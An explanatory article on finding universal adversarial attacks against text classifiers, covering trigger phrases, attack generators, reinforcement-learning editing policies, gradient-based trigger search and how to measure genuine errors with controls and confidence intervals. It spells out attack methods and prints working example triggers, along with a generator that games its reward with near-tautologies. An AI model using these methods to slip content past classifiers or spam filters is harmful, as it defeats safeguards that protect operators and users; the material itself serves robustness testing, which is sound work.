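# Universal black-box attacks on text models: finding them with reinforcement learning and reading what they show

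## What a universal black-box attack on a text model is

A universal attack on a text model is a single piece of text, or a single learned way of writing or editing text, that makes the model err on many inputs, including inputs not used to find it. The attack is black-box if whoever searches for it can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, the numbers set during training. A spammer might want such an attack to get mail past a filter. A tester wants one because an error that the same few words cause across many inputs reveals a regularity in the model's behaviour, while an error on one sentence may be an accident.

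Most of the models under test are classifiers, which assign each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. A classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It computes one score per label from the tokens, exponentiates each score, and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities that add up to one. It then outputs the label with the highest probability.

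An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model's decision changes, although a human reader would still give it the original label. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from sentiment analysis. The model classified a film review beginning "Visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful" as positive. When the words "zoning tapping fiennes" were added to the front, it classified the same review as negative.

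The other standard test task is natural language inference (NLI). The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a classifier built on the language model BERT. The premise is that Bin Ladin's agenda stood out in a certain network, and the hypothesis is that it stood out among those people. The classifier labelled the pair Entailment with 92% probability. Replacing the full stop at the end of the hypothesis with the letter g changed the label to Neutral, with 58% probability.

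That letter g is an input-specific attack, an edit for one pair of sentences. The three words in front of the film review are a universal attack because the same words work on many reviews. When Wallace and colleagues put them before every positive review in a test set, the model's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%.

### From pixels to tokens

The idea came from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern of small pixel changes, *v*, that alters a classifier's label on most natural images. They set two conditions. The size of *v* must stay under a limit, and for an image *x* drawn at random, the label of *x* + *v* must differ from the label of *x* with at least a chosen probability. They computed patterns from 10,000 training images, with no pixel value moving by more than 10 on a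 scale of about 250, and applied them to 50,000 images outside the search. On two of six networks the label changed for more than 90% of the images, and on the other four for 78% to 84%. A pattern computed on one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half the labels on each of the other five. (These rates count changed labels, whether or not the original label was right.)

Text does not allow the same procedure. A pixel is a number that can be raised or lowered slightly, and the model's gradients show an attacker which to do. A token is an entry in a list, so no token lies a small step away from "delightful" in the direction of "dreadful". *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, points out that the gradient of the output with respect to a word is not defined. A gradient does exist for the word's embedding, the list of numbers with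 which the model represents it, but a step in that space usually lands between words, and the attacker then has to round to a real one. An attacker also cannot try every trigger, because BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 28 trillion triggers of three tokens. Nor can changes to text be made imperceptibly small, since a reader can see any word that has changed.

Text versions appeared in 2019 and differed in what they kept constant across inputs. *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (2019), posted that January, used a constant rule for altering the text. Behjati and colleagues used a constant sequence of words, and found that adding a single word to the start of every news item could lower a classifier's accuracy from 93% to 50%. Both papers claim to be the first of their kind. Wallace and colleagues gave the fixed sequence its usual name,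 the universal trigger. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, Gao and Oates (2019) added the same small vector to the embedding of every token, because texts, unlike images, vary in length. Their attack is the most similar to the image attack but the least useful to a black-box tester, who can send a model words but not vectors. However, Gao and Oates do derive altered sentences from their vector in a second step.

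### Three things called universal

The word now covers three kinds of attack, and results for one do not automatically hold for another.

The plainest is the trigger: a fixed sequence of tokens that the attacker adds to any input. What stays constant is the text itself.

In the second kind, the constant part is a generator, a model that writes attack text without seeing the input. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, trained one to write hypotheses that an NLI classifier would label Entailment whatever the premise. Because the generator never receives the premise, each hypothesis it writes is a candidate universal attack, and a good generator can produce many different ones. Image researchers had already used generators this way. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a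 generator network trained to produce patterns that change the target's answer and differ from one another.

The third kind is an editing policy, which the attacker learns once and then uses to change each input differently. Maimon and Rokach (2022) introduced it in *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers* because prefixes, which put the same words in front of every text, look noticeably unnatural. They learned a single policy for choosing among a predefined set of edits meant to preserve the text's meaning. They report that it generalised to new texts from as few as 500 training texts.

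A trained policy counts as universal because it applies what it has learned about a target from some texts to others. One could object that an ordinary program that finds the most important words in a text and swaps them for synonyms also runs unchanged on every input, and nobody calls it a universal attack. Chen and colleagues observe that such programs use the same static procedure against every target, whereas a trained policy has learned from one particular target's responses. If the policy works on texts it has not seen, the weakness it exploits is shared between texts, even though no two edits need look alike.

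### The common objective

Wallace and colleagues write the search for a trigger as a minimisation problem. With slightly more general notation the same line covers all three kinds of attack:

$$\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(a(x)))\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs on which the attack should work, such as positive film reviews. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that distribution. The tester searches for the attack $a$, and $a(x)$ is the text that the target model $f$ receives when the attack is applied to $x$. The wrong label that the attacker wants from the model is $\tilde{y}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model is from giving that label; for classifiers it is usually the negative log probability of $\tilde{y}$.

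In Chen and colleagues' BERT example, the edit raised the probability of Neutral from at most 8% to 58%, which lowered the loss from at least 2.5 to about 0.54. While an input-specific attack tries to lower the loss on a single input, a universal attack has to lower the average loss across inputs. An attack that does very well on a few inputs and nothing on the rest therefore scores poorly.

The form of $a$ depends on the kind of attack. For a trigger, $a(x)$ is the trigger joined to $x$, and the search is over token sequences. For a generator, $x$ is a premise and $a(x)$ is that premise plus a hypothesis the generator wrote blind. For an editing policy, $a(x)$ is an edited version of $x$. The last two attacks involve chance, so the average is also taken over the texts the generator or policy might produce. In both cases, the search is over the parameters of a neural network.

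The formula describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Behjati and colleagues also give the non-targeted form, in which the attacker maximises the loss for the correct label and accepts any wrong answer. When there are only two labels, the two forms are the same in practice.

The formula differs from a useful test in two ways. First, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the wrong label rises from 60% to 99%, even though the decision has already flipped. Testers therefore use the loss to search but report how many decisions flip on held-out inputs. Second, the formula doesn't require the correct answer to stay the same. Putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would lower the loss but also change what the review says, so Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their sentiment triggers.

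### What the tester can see

The minimisation method depends on the tester's access to the target model. With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can compute how the loss would respond to small changes in any embedding. With black-box access, the tester submits inputs and gets back either labels or the model's confidences. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks using either kind of output under query access. Papers on text attacks such as *SEP-Attack* (2026) and *PivotAttack* (2026) distinguish soft-label access, which returns all the probabilities, from hard-label access, which returns only the chosen answer.

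Suppose an edit lowers the probability of Entailment from 92% to 60%. A soft-label tester sees the 32-point drop and builds on that edit, while a hard-label tester sees the answer Entailment both times and learns almost nothing. *PivotAttack* accordingly calls hard-label access the most challenging setting. *SEP-Attack* describes methods that work in this setting by estimating the boundary between two answers.

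Soft-label access is common enough to matter outside the laboratory. Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe, answers questions about a text by returning a probability for each answer option, and writes no text of its own. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev using only these probabilities, without its weights, its tokenizer or the scores from before the conversion to probabilities. On each of 12 datasets, they used ten documents to search for one suffix. The resulting suffixes changed Jev's answer on 43% of the documents not used in the search, while a neutral note changed none. The search was evolutionary and did not use reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about the black-box setting in general, not about any one search method.

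In the most restricted setting, the tester sends no queries during the search. Na, Choi and Lee (2025) argue in *Q-FAKER* that this is the realistic case, because a model usually sits inside a larger system that hides its raw output, and because thousands of queries look suspicious. The first reason does not apply to Jev, whose product is its probabilities. Na and colleagues train their own model, a surrogate, for the same task on different data. They use it to write one altered text per input, then send that text to the target once. The attack worked on 54.6% of inputs in a dataset about sensitive information and 0.7% in a spam dataset, so a surrogate can work well or hardly at all. They call their setting "hard black-box", which is easy to confuse with hard-label access.

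An attack may also need different access to the model during the search than during use. Wallace and colleagues needed gradients to find their triggers, but anyone can paste a finished trigger into an input without first querying the model. A generator's sentences can be reused in the same way. An editing policy may still need queries. The one that Chen and colleagues trained queries the target on each new text to find out which words matter and which replacements work, and it is allowed 20 queries in their NLI tests.

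### Learning from outputs alone

Without access to the target's weights, the tester cannot compute the gradient of the target's loss. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by computing a gradient for the attacker's own model instead.

The attacker's model defines a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next token or edit. In Guo and colleagues' generator, the probabilities cover every token in the vocabulary and depend on the tokens generated so far. Drawing tokens from those probabilities produces a sample, a complete piece of attack text. The tester sends the sample to the target model and turns the output into a reward, a single number that is higher for a better attack. Chen and colleagues calculate the reward by averaging the drop in the true label's probability with a score for how close the edited text stays to the original. In their BERT example, the probability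 of Entailment fell from 92% to at most 42%, so the first part of the reward would be at least 0.50.

Then comes the update. In the policy-gradient method, which Chen and colleagues use, it is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x'_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\eta$ for the size of the step and $b$ for the number of inputs in the batch. For each input $x_i$ the policy $\pi_\theta$ has produced a sample $x'_i$, which earned the reward $r_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes that sample more probable. A large reward therefore pushes the policy strongly towards texts like the sample, and a negative reward pushes it away.

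The target model enters this formula only through $r_i$, so its gradient is never needed. The method works with discrete tokens because the probability of choosing each token changes smoothly with $\theta$. The attack becomes universal because each step averages over a batch of different inputs, as the common objective requires.

The drawback is that the reward usually arrives only when the whole text is finished, and it doesn't show which token was responsible for it. Guo and colleagues warn that a policy starting from scratch writes mostly gibberish that gets zero reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

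## Setting up a test whose failures are real errors

The reward in such a search rises whenever the target model moves towards the label the tester wants. It rises by the same amount whether that label is a mistake or the right answer to a text that now means something else. To separate the two cases, write $y(x)$ for the correct answer to an input $x$. The target model $f$ makes an error on the attacked text $a(x)$ when

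$$f(a(x)) \neq y(a(x)).$$

Testers usually know $y(x)$, because people have labelled the original dataset, but nobody has labelled the altered texts. Testers can reuse the original label only if the attack is label-preserving, meaning $y(a(x)) = y(x)$. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore call an attack successful only if it fools the model and meets the tester's stated constraints.

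### What to settle before the search

The tester first defines the target decision by choosing one question, a set of inputs whose correct answer is known, and the wrong answer to aim for. The tester then removes inputs that the model already gets wrong, since there is no correct decision to change. Liu and colleagues, in their study of Jev, also removed correct decisions with a probability below 80% to avoid counting flips of borderline decisions.

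The test must also specify which part of the input the attacker may change. Someone who emails a company controls the email but not the question the company's software pairs with it, so a realistic test keeps the question fixed. In NLI, the parts that could be changed are the premise and the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues let their policy edit both during training but only the hypothesis in the final test, to match earlier work.

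A length limit is necessary because longer attacks work better. In the sentiment attack by Wallace and colleagues, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, the three-word trigger to 29% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. Setting the limit in tokens is safer than setting it in words, because an attacker can get around a word limit by leaving out spaces.

The query budget needs a defined unit, because a universal search scores each candidate on a batch of inputs. Trying 5,000 candidates on ten documents each takes 50,000 queries. Learned attackers also use queries during training, which the usual count of queries per input omits. For example, the averages of 13 to 16 queries in Chen and colleagues' NLI tests cover only the attack on each new text.

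Any comparison between search methods must hold all of this constant, including the rule for keeping labels. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextFooler, a program that ranks the words of a text by how much deleting each one lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then swaps the top-ranked words for near-synonyms until the label changes. The paper reported a higher success rate than that of an earlier genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate, 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's rules and 12.0% to 10.6% under stricter ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from accepting looser synonyms. However, the genetic algorithm needed more than 40 times as many queries, so a tight limit on queries could reverse the ranking again.

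### Keeping the correct answer unchanged

The simplest rule is a list of forbidden words, such as the published lexicon that Wallace and colleagues used to ban sentiment words. But a lexicon only covers individual words, and a few neutral words together can reverse the meaning of a whole review. For example, "Nobody called it" contains no sentiment word, but it negates "thoroughly delightful" when placed before it.

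Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found this in fact checking, where a model classifies evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient. They searched for single words that would change the model's answer when placed before a claim, for example from Supports to Refutes. Of the 18 best triggers, 8 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". The evidence may really refute a claim that now begins with "nothing", so the model's new answer is often correct.

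Triggers meant to change the model's prediction from Supports to Refutes lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.938 to 0.060. The researchers then repeated the search with an added term that favoured triggers that preserved the claim's meaning. Only one negation remained among the 18 best triggers, and F1 fell only to 0.702. Much of the original drop therefore probably came from triggers that changed the claim's meaning. The exact share is unclear because the added term may also have excluded some triggers that preserved it.

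Liu and colleagues banned words that name the subject of the question. When Jev has to say whether a news text is about sports, for example, the suffix may not contain words such as "team" or "league". The ban suits questions about topic, because text that never mentions the subject can hardly change what the document is about. It does not suit questions about sentiment, so the researchers left film reviews out of their totals. The ban is also safer with their search, which assembles suffixes from about 110 permitted words, than it would be with a generator that can use the whole vocabulary. Without using a banned word, such a generator could write that the text above was pasted by mistake and the real item concerns interest rates, and a reader might well change their answer.

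A similarity score needs no list. An encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, processes the original and the altered text, and the tester computes the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. TextFooler accepts an edit only if the score stays above a threshold.

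This rule also fails on negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating it gave 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless rewording also accepts the reversal. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same problem with short pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". This is probably because these scores mostly measure whether two texts share a topic, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) discusses. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse. Similarity models that output a grade instead of a cosine do little better. The triggers that Atanasova and colleagues found for turning Supports into Refutes still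 averaged 4.27 out of 5.

Stricter thresholds help with synonym swaps. TextFooler's filter had allowed a change from "riveting" to "baffling" in a film review. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.90 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, values they chose from human ratings, and added a grammar checker. People then agreed, on average, that the edits preserved meaning. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Most of that drop came from the limit on swapped words. Without it, the success rate rose back to 53–87%. A trigger adds words instead of replacing them, so that limit doesn't apply and only the weaker sentence-level check is left. In a long document, a few added words will barely change the sentence similarity score.

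### Asking people

Human review is the only one of these methods to check the label directly, but the wording of the question affects the result. Jin and colleagues asked two judges whether altered sentences were similar to the originals and concluded that TextFooler preserved meaning. Morris and colleagues object that people call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words. Morris's group instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70.

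Other reviews have also found that attacks often change a text's meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters tended to disagree that the substituted words preserved meaning, for every attack tested. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) did well on automatic scores, but reviewers judged that 7% of its samples kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

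Reviewers should check the successful attacks, because a random sample of all attacked texts makes the attacks look better at preserving meaning than the successful ones are. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote the attacks by hand. The sentiment stayed the same in 90% of the attempts that failed to fool the classifier but in only 58% of those that succeeded. We would expect this gap with a reasonably good classifier, since really changing the sentiment is an easy way to change its answer. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" success rate, which counts a changed answer only if human annotators agree that the text kept its meaning.

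An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern from early modern English. Having people do the target model's task on the altered text checks the label more directly. For *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), annotators gave their own verdicts on 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 rewriting techniques. The researchers dropped every technique that kept the original verdict in 80% of cases or fewer. The remaining 15 kept it in 90% of cases, and most of the failures were ambiguous claims rather than reversed verdicts.

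*EST-PRM* (2026), a test of models that grade mathematical reasoning, shows how to keep reviewers impartial. Three annotators checked 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of attack or the scores the models had given. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the researchers removed invalid items before computing results. Human review like this is too slow to run inside a search that tries thousands of candidates, so an automatic rule has to guide the search and people have to check what it finds.

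### Hypotheses that follow from everything

In NLI, a search for universal attacks can return a hypothesis that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose a tester wants one hypothesis that the classifier labels Entailment whatever the premise, and the search returns "something exists", which gets that label for 97% of premises. The sentence does follow from nearly every premise, so the classifier is right nearly every time.

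The generator that Guo and colleagues trained had this problem. Its reward combined the target's entailment score with terms for fluency and against repetition, but had no term for whether Entailment was the wrong answer. The best sample from their soft Q-learning method was "the person X is X", with a hyphenated name for X, and the classifier labelled it Entailment for 97.40% of the test premises. A policy-gradient generator produced a nearly empty sentence, "it's", which scored 90.48%. "X is X" is close to a tautology, which every premise entails, though some annotators might still answer Neutral because the name has nothing to do with the premise. Either way, the 97.40% can't be used as an error rate.

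One repair is to have people label the hypothesis against a sample of premises and count only the pairs where they reject entailment. Another uses logic. Unless a premise contradicts itself, it cannot entail both a hypothesis $H$ and its negation. If $e(H)$ is the share of premises for which the classifier outputs Entailment, then the share with at least one error across the two questions is at least

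$$e(H) + e(\text{not } H) - 1.$$

Suppose a classifier predicts that 95% of premises entail a hypothesis and 60% entail its negation. It must then predict both for at least 55% of premises (95 + 60 − 100), and at least one of the two predictions is wrong for each of those premises. This gives a lower bound on errors without anyone labelling the data. If the classifier predicts entailment for "something exists" on 97% of premises and for "nothing exists" on perhaps 2%, the bound is below zero and proves no error.

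Attacks that start from true entailments have the opposite problem. Wallace and colleagues put single words in front of hypotheses from SNLI, an NLI dataset built from image captions. "Nobody" cut one model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%, mostly by producing Contradiction, which is a defensible answer if the word reads as a denial. "Championship" cut accuracy to 0.83% and denies nothing, so negation cannot explain the whole effect. But an added word can still make the hypothesis claim more than the premise supports. Adding a separate sentence to the premise is safer, because whatever followed from the premise before still follows unless the new sentence retracts something.

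### Controls

An answer can flip for reasons other than the words the search found, and each control accounts for one of them. Sending the clean input again shows how often the answer changes without any attack. Inserting neutral text of the same length in the same place shows the effect of adding any text. If the search began from hand-written text, the tester also tests the original version to see how much the search contributed. Wallace and colleagues used a related control in question answering, inserting only the answer they wanted without the rest of the trigger.

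The matching control for a learned attacker is the same attacker before training. Chen and colleagues' untrained policy reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 5.73%, and their trained policy reduced it to 2.03%. Comparing the trained policy only with BERT's accuracy without an attack would have attributed the whole drop to training, although the untrained policy also produced most of it.

Some models give slightly different outputs for identical inputs, so the tester has to decide in advance how many queries to make and what counts as a flip. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer on 30% of queries about an attacked document. Over ten queries, a tester who counts a single wrong answer as a flip has a 97% chance of recording one, while a tester who requires a majority (six or more) has about a 5% chance. The controls need the same number of queries and the same rule as the attack.

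### Counting errors

Attack success rate is the share of initially correct decisions that the attack turns into errors. Post-attack accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack. If the inputs it got wrong at the start stay wrong, the two are related by

$$\text{post-attack accuracy} = \text{original accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on a set of film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. That is a success rate of 1 − 11.5/86.0 = 86.6%, the figure that Morris and colleagues list. Some papers instead compute post-attack accuracy only on inputs that the model first got right, so that it equals one minus the success rate.

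In an invented example, a shop's classifier decides whether a customer's message reports a delivery problem. The tester has 250 messages that do. The classifier labels 220 of them correctly, an accuracy of 88%, and the tester sets the other 30 aside. The tester uses 20 of the correctly labelled messages for the search and holds out the remaining 200. The attacker may add up to eight tokens to the end of a message, but they can't include words about delivery or withdraw the complaint. The search tries 1,000 suffixes on the 20 search messages and keeps the best. The tester then sends each held-out message ten times under each condition and counts a flip when at least six of the ten answers are wrong.

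| Condition | Flips | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suffix, search messages | 15 of 20 | 75% | 51–91% |
| Best suffix, held-out messages | 88 of 200 | 44% | 37–51% |
| The same, after human review | 80 of 200 | 40% | 33–47% |
| Starting text without search | 10 of 200 | 5% | 2–9% |
| Neutral text of equal length | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1–6% |
| Clean messages sent again | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0–2% |

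Reviewers rejected eight flips because the suffix had changed the right answer. The denominator stays at 200 because nobody reviewed the messages that did not flip. The attack success rate is therefore 40%, and post-attack accuracy on messages of this kind is 0.88 × 0.60, or about 53%.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ inputs, a good approximation is

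$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times 0.60}{200}} = 0.40 \pm 0.068,$$

or 33% to 47%. The approximation breaks down for small samples and for rates near zero, so the table uses exact binomial intervals, as Liu and colleagues do. The interval describes this one suffix on messages like these. A second search might find a better or worse suffix, and only repeating the search would show how much that varies.

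On the search messages, the same suffix appeared to work 75% of the time. The confidence interval around that figure, 51% to 91%, excludes the held-out rate because the formula assumes that the messages played no part in choosing the suffix. Luck alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose all 1,000 suffixes had a true success rate of 20% and their results were independent. The chance that a given suffix flips ten or more of 20 messages is only 0.26%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 93%. The tester would very likely pick a suffix that seemed to work at least half the time, but its expected success rate on new messages would still be 20%.

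The same thing happens when the tester saves several versions of a trained attacker and picks the best, so this choice needs a third set of inputs, separate from those used for training and final measurement. The third set must be large enough to tell the versions apart. On a text-generation task, Chen and colleagues had four saved versions that each left the target with 68% accuracy on 50 development inputs. On the evaluation data, they left it with 2% to 22%.

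## Finding triggers with gradients when the weights are available

Wallace and colleagues found the best-known triggers with a white-box search. They had the weights of the models they attacked, so they could estimate, before running the model on any replacement word, how much each one would lower the loss. Later papers, including those on black-box attacks, often use this search as their baseline.

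### The search step by step

The tester chooses the trigger's length and starts from filler, such as "the the the" for three words. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the token closest to the average of all embeddings and using several random restarts, and got similar results.

The tester then puts the current trigger in front of a batch of inputs that share a correct label, such as positive film reviews, and computes the average loss for the wrong label, Negative. A backward pass gives the gradient of that loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding. For each coordinate of the embedding, the gradient contains a number that measures how fast the loss changes as that coordinate increases.

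From the gradient, the tester estimates the effect of every possible replacement. Suppose position $i$ of the trigger holds a token with embedding $e_i$, and the gradient there is $g_i$. Replacing it with a token $v$, whose embedding is $e_v$, changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta_i(v) = (e_v - e_i)\cdot g_i.$$

This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the new token. It takes one dot product per vocabulary token, and for the models in the paper, scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than running the model once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to attack character-level classifiers one text at a time. *White-to-Black* (2019) reports that finding the best single flip takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Wallace's group applied the same estimate to a gradient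 averaged over many texts.

The search uses the estimates only to shortlist candidates. For each position, it takes the tokens with the lowest estimates (20 for sentiment, 40 for NLI), runs the model with each one in place, and records the true loss on the batch. It works from left to right, so it tests candidates for the second position with the new first word already there.

For classifiers, the search kept only the best trigger at each position. For reading comprehension, it used beam search, which keeps several partial triggers in case the best first word is a poor start. With five partial triggers and 20 candidates for the next position, it scored 100 combinations and kept the best five. Beam search helped substantially for reading comprehension but made little or no difference for classifiers. When the search reached the end of the trigger, it took a new batch, computed a new gradient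 and started again, until the trigger stopped changing. The final measurement used separate test data.

### One replacement by hand

This example uses two coordinates, although real embeddings usually have hundreds. Suppose the current token is at (0, 0) and the batch contains two reviews, A and B. The gradient is (3, −1) on review A and (−1, −3) on review B, so the average is (1, −2). For a candidate token at (1, 1), the estimated change in the average loss is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1.

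| Candidate | Estimate, review A | Estimate, review B | Average estimate | True average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| (0.5, −1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.75 |

The candidate at (−1, 1) has the lowest average estimate, so it is the first to try. If the attack targeted only review B, (1, 1) would be the better choice, but it is expected to make the attack on review A worse.

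In the last column, we assume that moving to a token at $(p, q)$ actually changes the average loss by $p - 2q + (p-q)^2$. The slope of this function at (0, 0) is (1, −2), the same as before, so the squared term doesn't affect the gradient there. The candidate at (−1, 1) looked best by the gradient estimate, but it raises the loss by 1. Running the model on the shortlist reveals this, and the search picks (1, 1) instead.

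### Why the estimate can be wrong

*ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that reveal what parts of a language model respond to, states the assumption behind this kind of search, which is that the gradient value for a token predicts how the loss will change when that token is swapped in. The assumption is safest for tokens close to the current one. However, the estimated change grows in proportion to distance, so distant tokens, whose estimates are least reliable, can easily rank highest on the shortlist.

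*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of distance in a related search for glitch tokens, which language models cannot repeat correctly. It used the same kind of estimate to predict how uncertain each token would make the model, and by default it considered only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. Widening the neighbourhood generally reduced the number of glitch tokens found, and removing the limit reduced it significantly. The best neighbourhood size may be different for a trigger search because the goal is different.

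Wallace and colleagues set no such limit and relied on testing more candidates. In an attack on a sentiment model with a five-word trigger, testing more candidates per position greatly improved the results. The extra candidates also help with a second source of error. The estimates for every position come from the old trigger, so the gradient at the second position is out of date once the first word has changed.

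### What the 2019 triggers achieved

The film-review trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" had a counterpart for negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. A second sentiment model used ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from its context, so there was no fixed table of word embeddings to search. The researchers searched over characters instead and found a made-up four-character word that reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

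The NLI attack put one word in front of each hypothesis. The search for these words used the averaged gradients of two models and left out a third. For Entailment pairs, each of the five best words reduced the accuracy of all three models from about 90% to below 2%. For Neutral pairs, accuracy fell from 80–85% to between 0.5% and 29%, depending on the word and the model. Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack, with accuracy falling from about 85% to between 61% and 80%.

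The reading comprehension test used SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting a few words from a paragraph. The researchers chose a wrong answer in advance, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and searched for words to put around it. They added the full phrase to the start of each paragraph and counted a success only when the model selected exactly the chosen answer.

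| Question type | Questions | Success, answer alone | Success, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% |

These successes are more clearly errors than the NLI results, some of which came from negations such as "nobody". Adding stray words that include "new york" to the top of a paragraph doesn't change where a battle took place. The rest of the trigger also worked with other answers. When the researchers replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and changed nothing else, the success rate was 49.2%.

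The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 72% for "why" questions. That result comes from a different model, which the researchers queried repeatedly to find which words they could delete from the trigger.

### Moving through embedding space and rounding

Behjati and colleagues instead moved the embedding of each trigger word a step in the direction of the gradient, or against it for a targeted attack. They then replaced the result with the vocabulary word whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction.

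In the two-dimensional example, a step of size 1 against the gradient leads from (0, 0) to (−1, 2). The candidate closest in direction is (−1, 1), which is also the first choice of Wallace's method. The two methods would disagree if there were a fourth token at (−3, 1). Its estimate would be −5, which would put it at the top of Wallace's shortlist. The projection method would still choose (−1, 1), because its cosine similarity with (−1, 2) is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the fourth token. The projection method as published doesn't test a shortlist on the model, so it doesn't detect a bad choice immediately. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar method and found that their own converged faster.

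The projection method still broke a news classifier. Behjati and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, trained to sort news into four categories. Adding one word halved its accuracy, two reduced it to 30.1% and three to 25.4%. A classifier that puts every item in the same category would score 25%, and under attack this one put most items in Sci/Tech. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the search caused most of the drop.

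The one-word result depends heavily on the classifier and on where the word goes. The best single word left accuracy at 88.7% at the end of the text and 92.0% in the middle. With one word at the beginning, an LSTM that reads in both directions kept 89.1% accuracy, and one that averages its output over all words kept 87.9%. Three words at the beginning reduced both models' accuracy to below 29%. The search allowed words about the topic, and the ten-word trigger contains "tech" and "astrobiology". A reader would probably still label an attacked sports report as Sports, but a stricter test would exclude such words.

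A newer method postpones the rounding until the end. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, let each trigger position hold a mixture of tokens:

$$\delta_k = \sum_{v} P_{k,v}\, e_v$$

Here $P_{k,v}$ is the share of token $v$ at position $k$. The shares can change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them, with some random noise added to keep the search from settling too early. Afterwards, the tester takes the highest-scoring token at each position. This can weaken the trigger, since an equal mixture of the tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) lies at (0, 1), where there may be no token.

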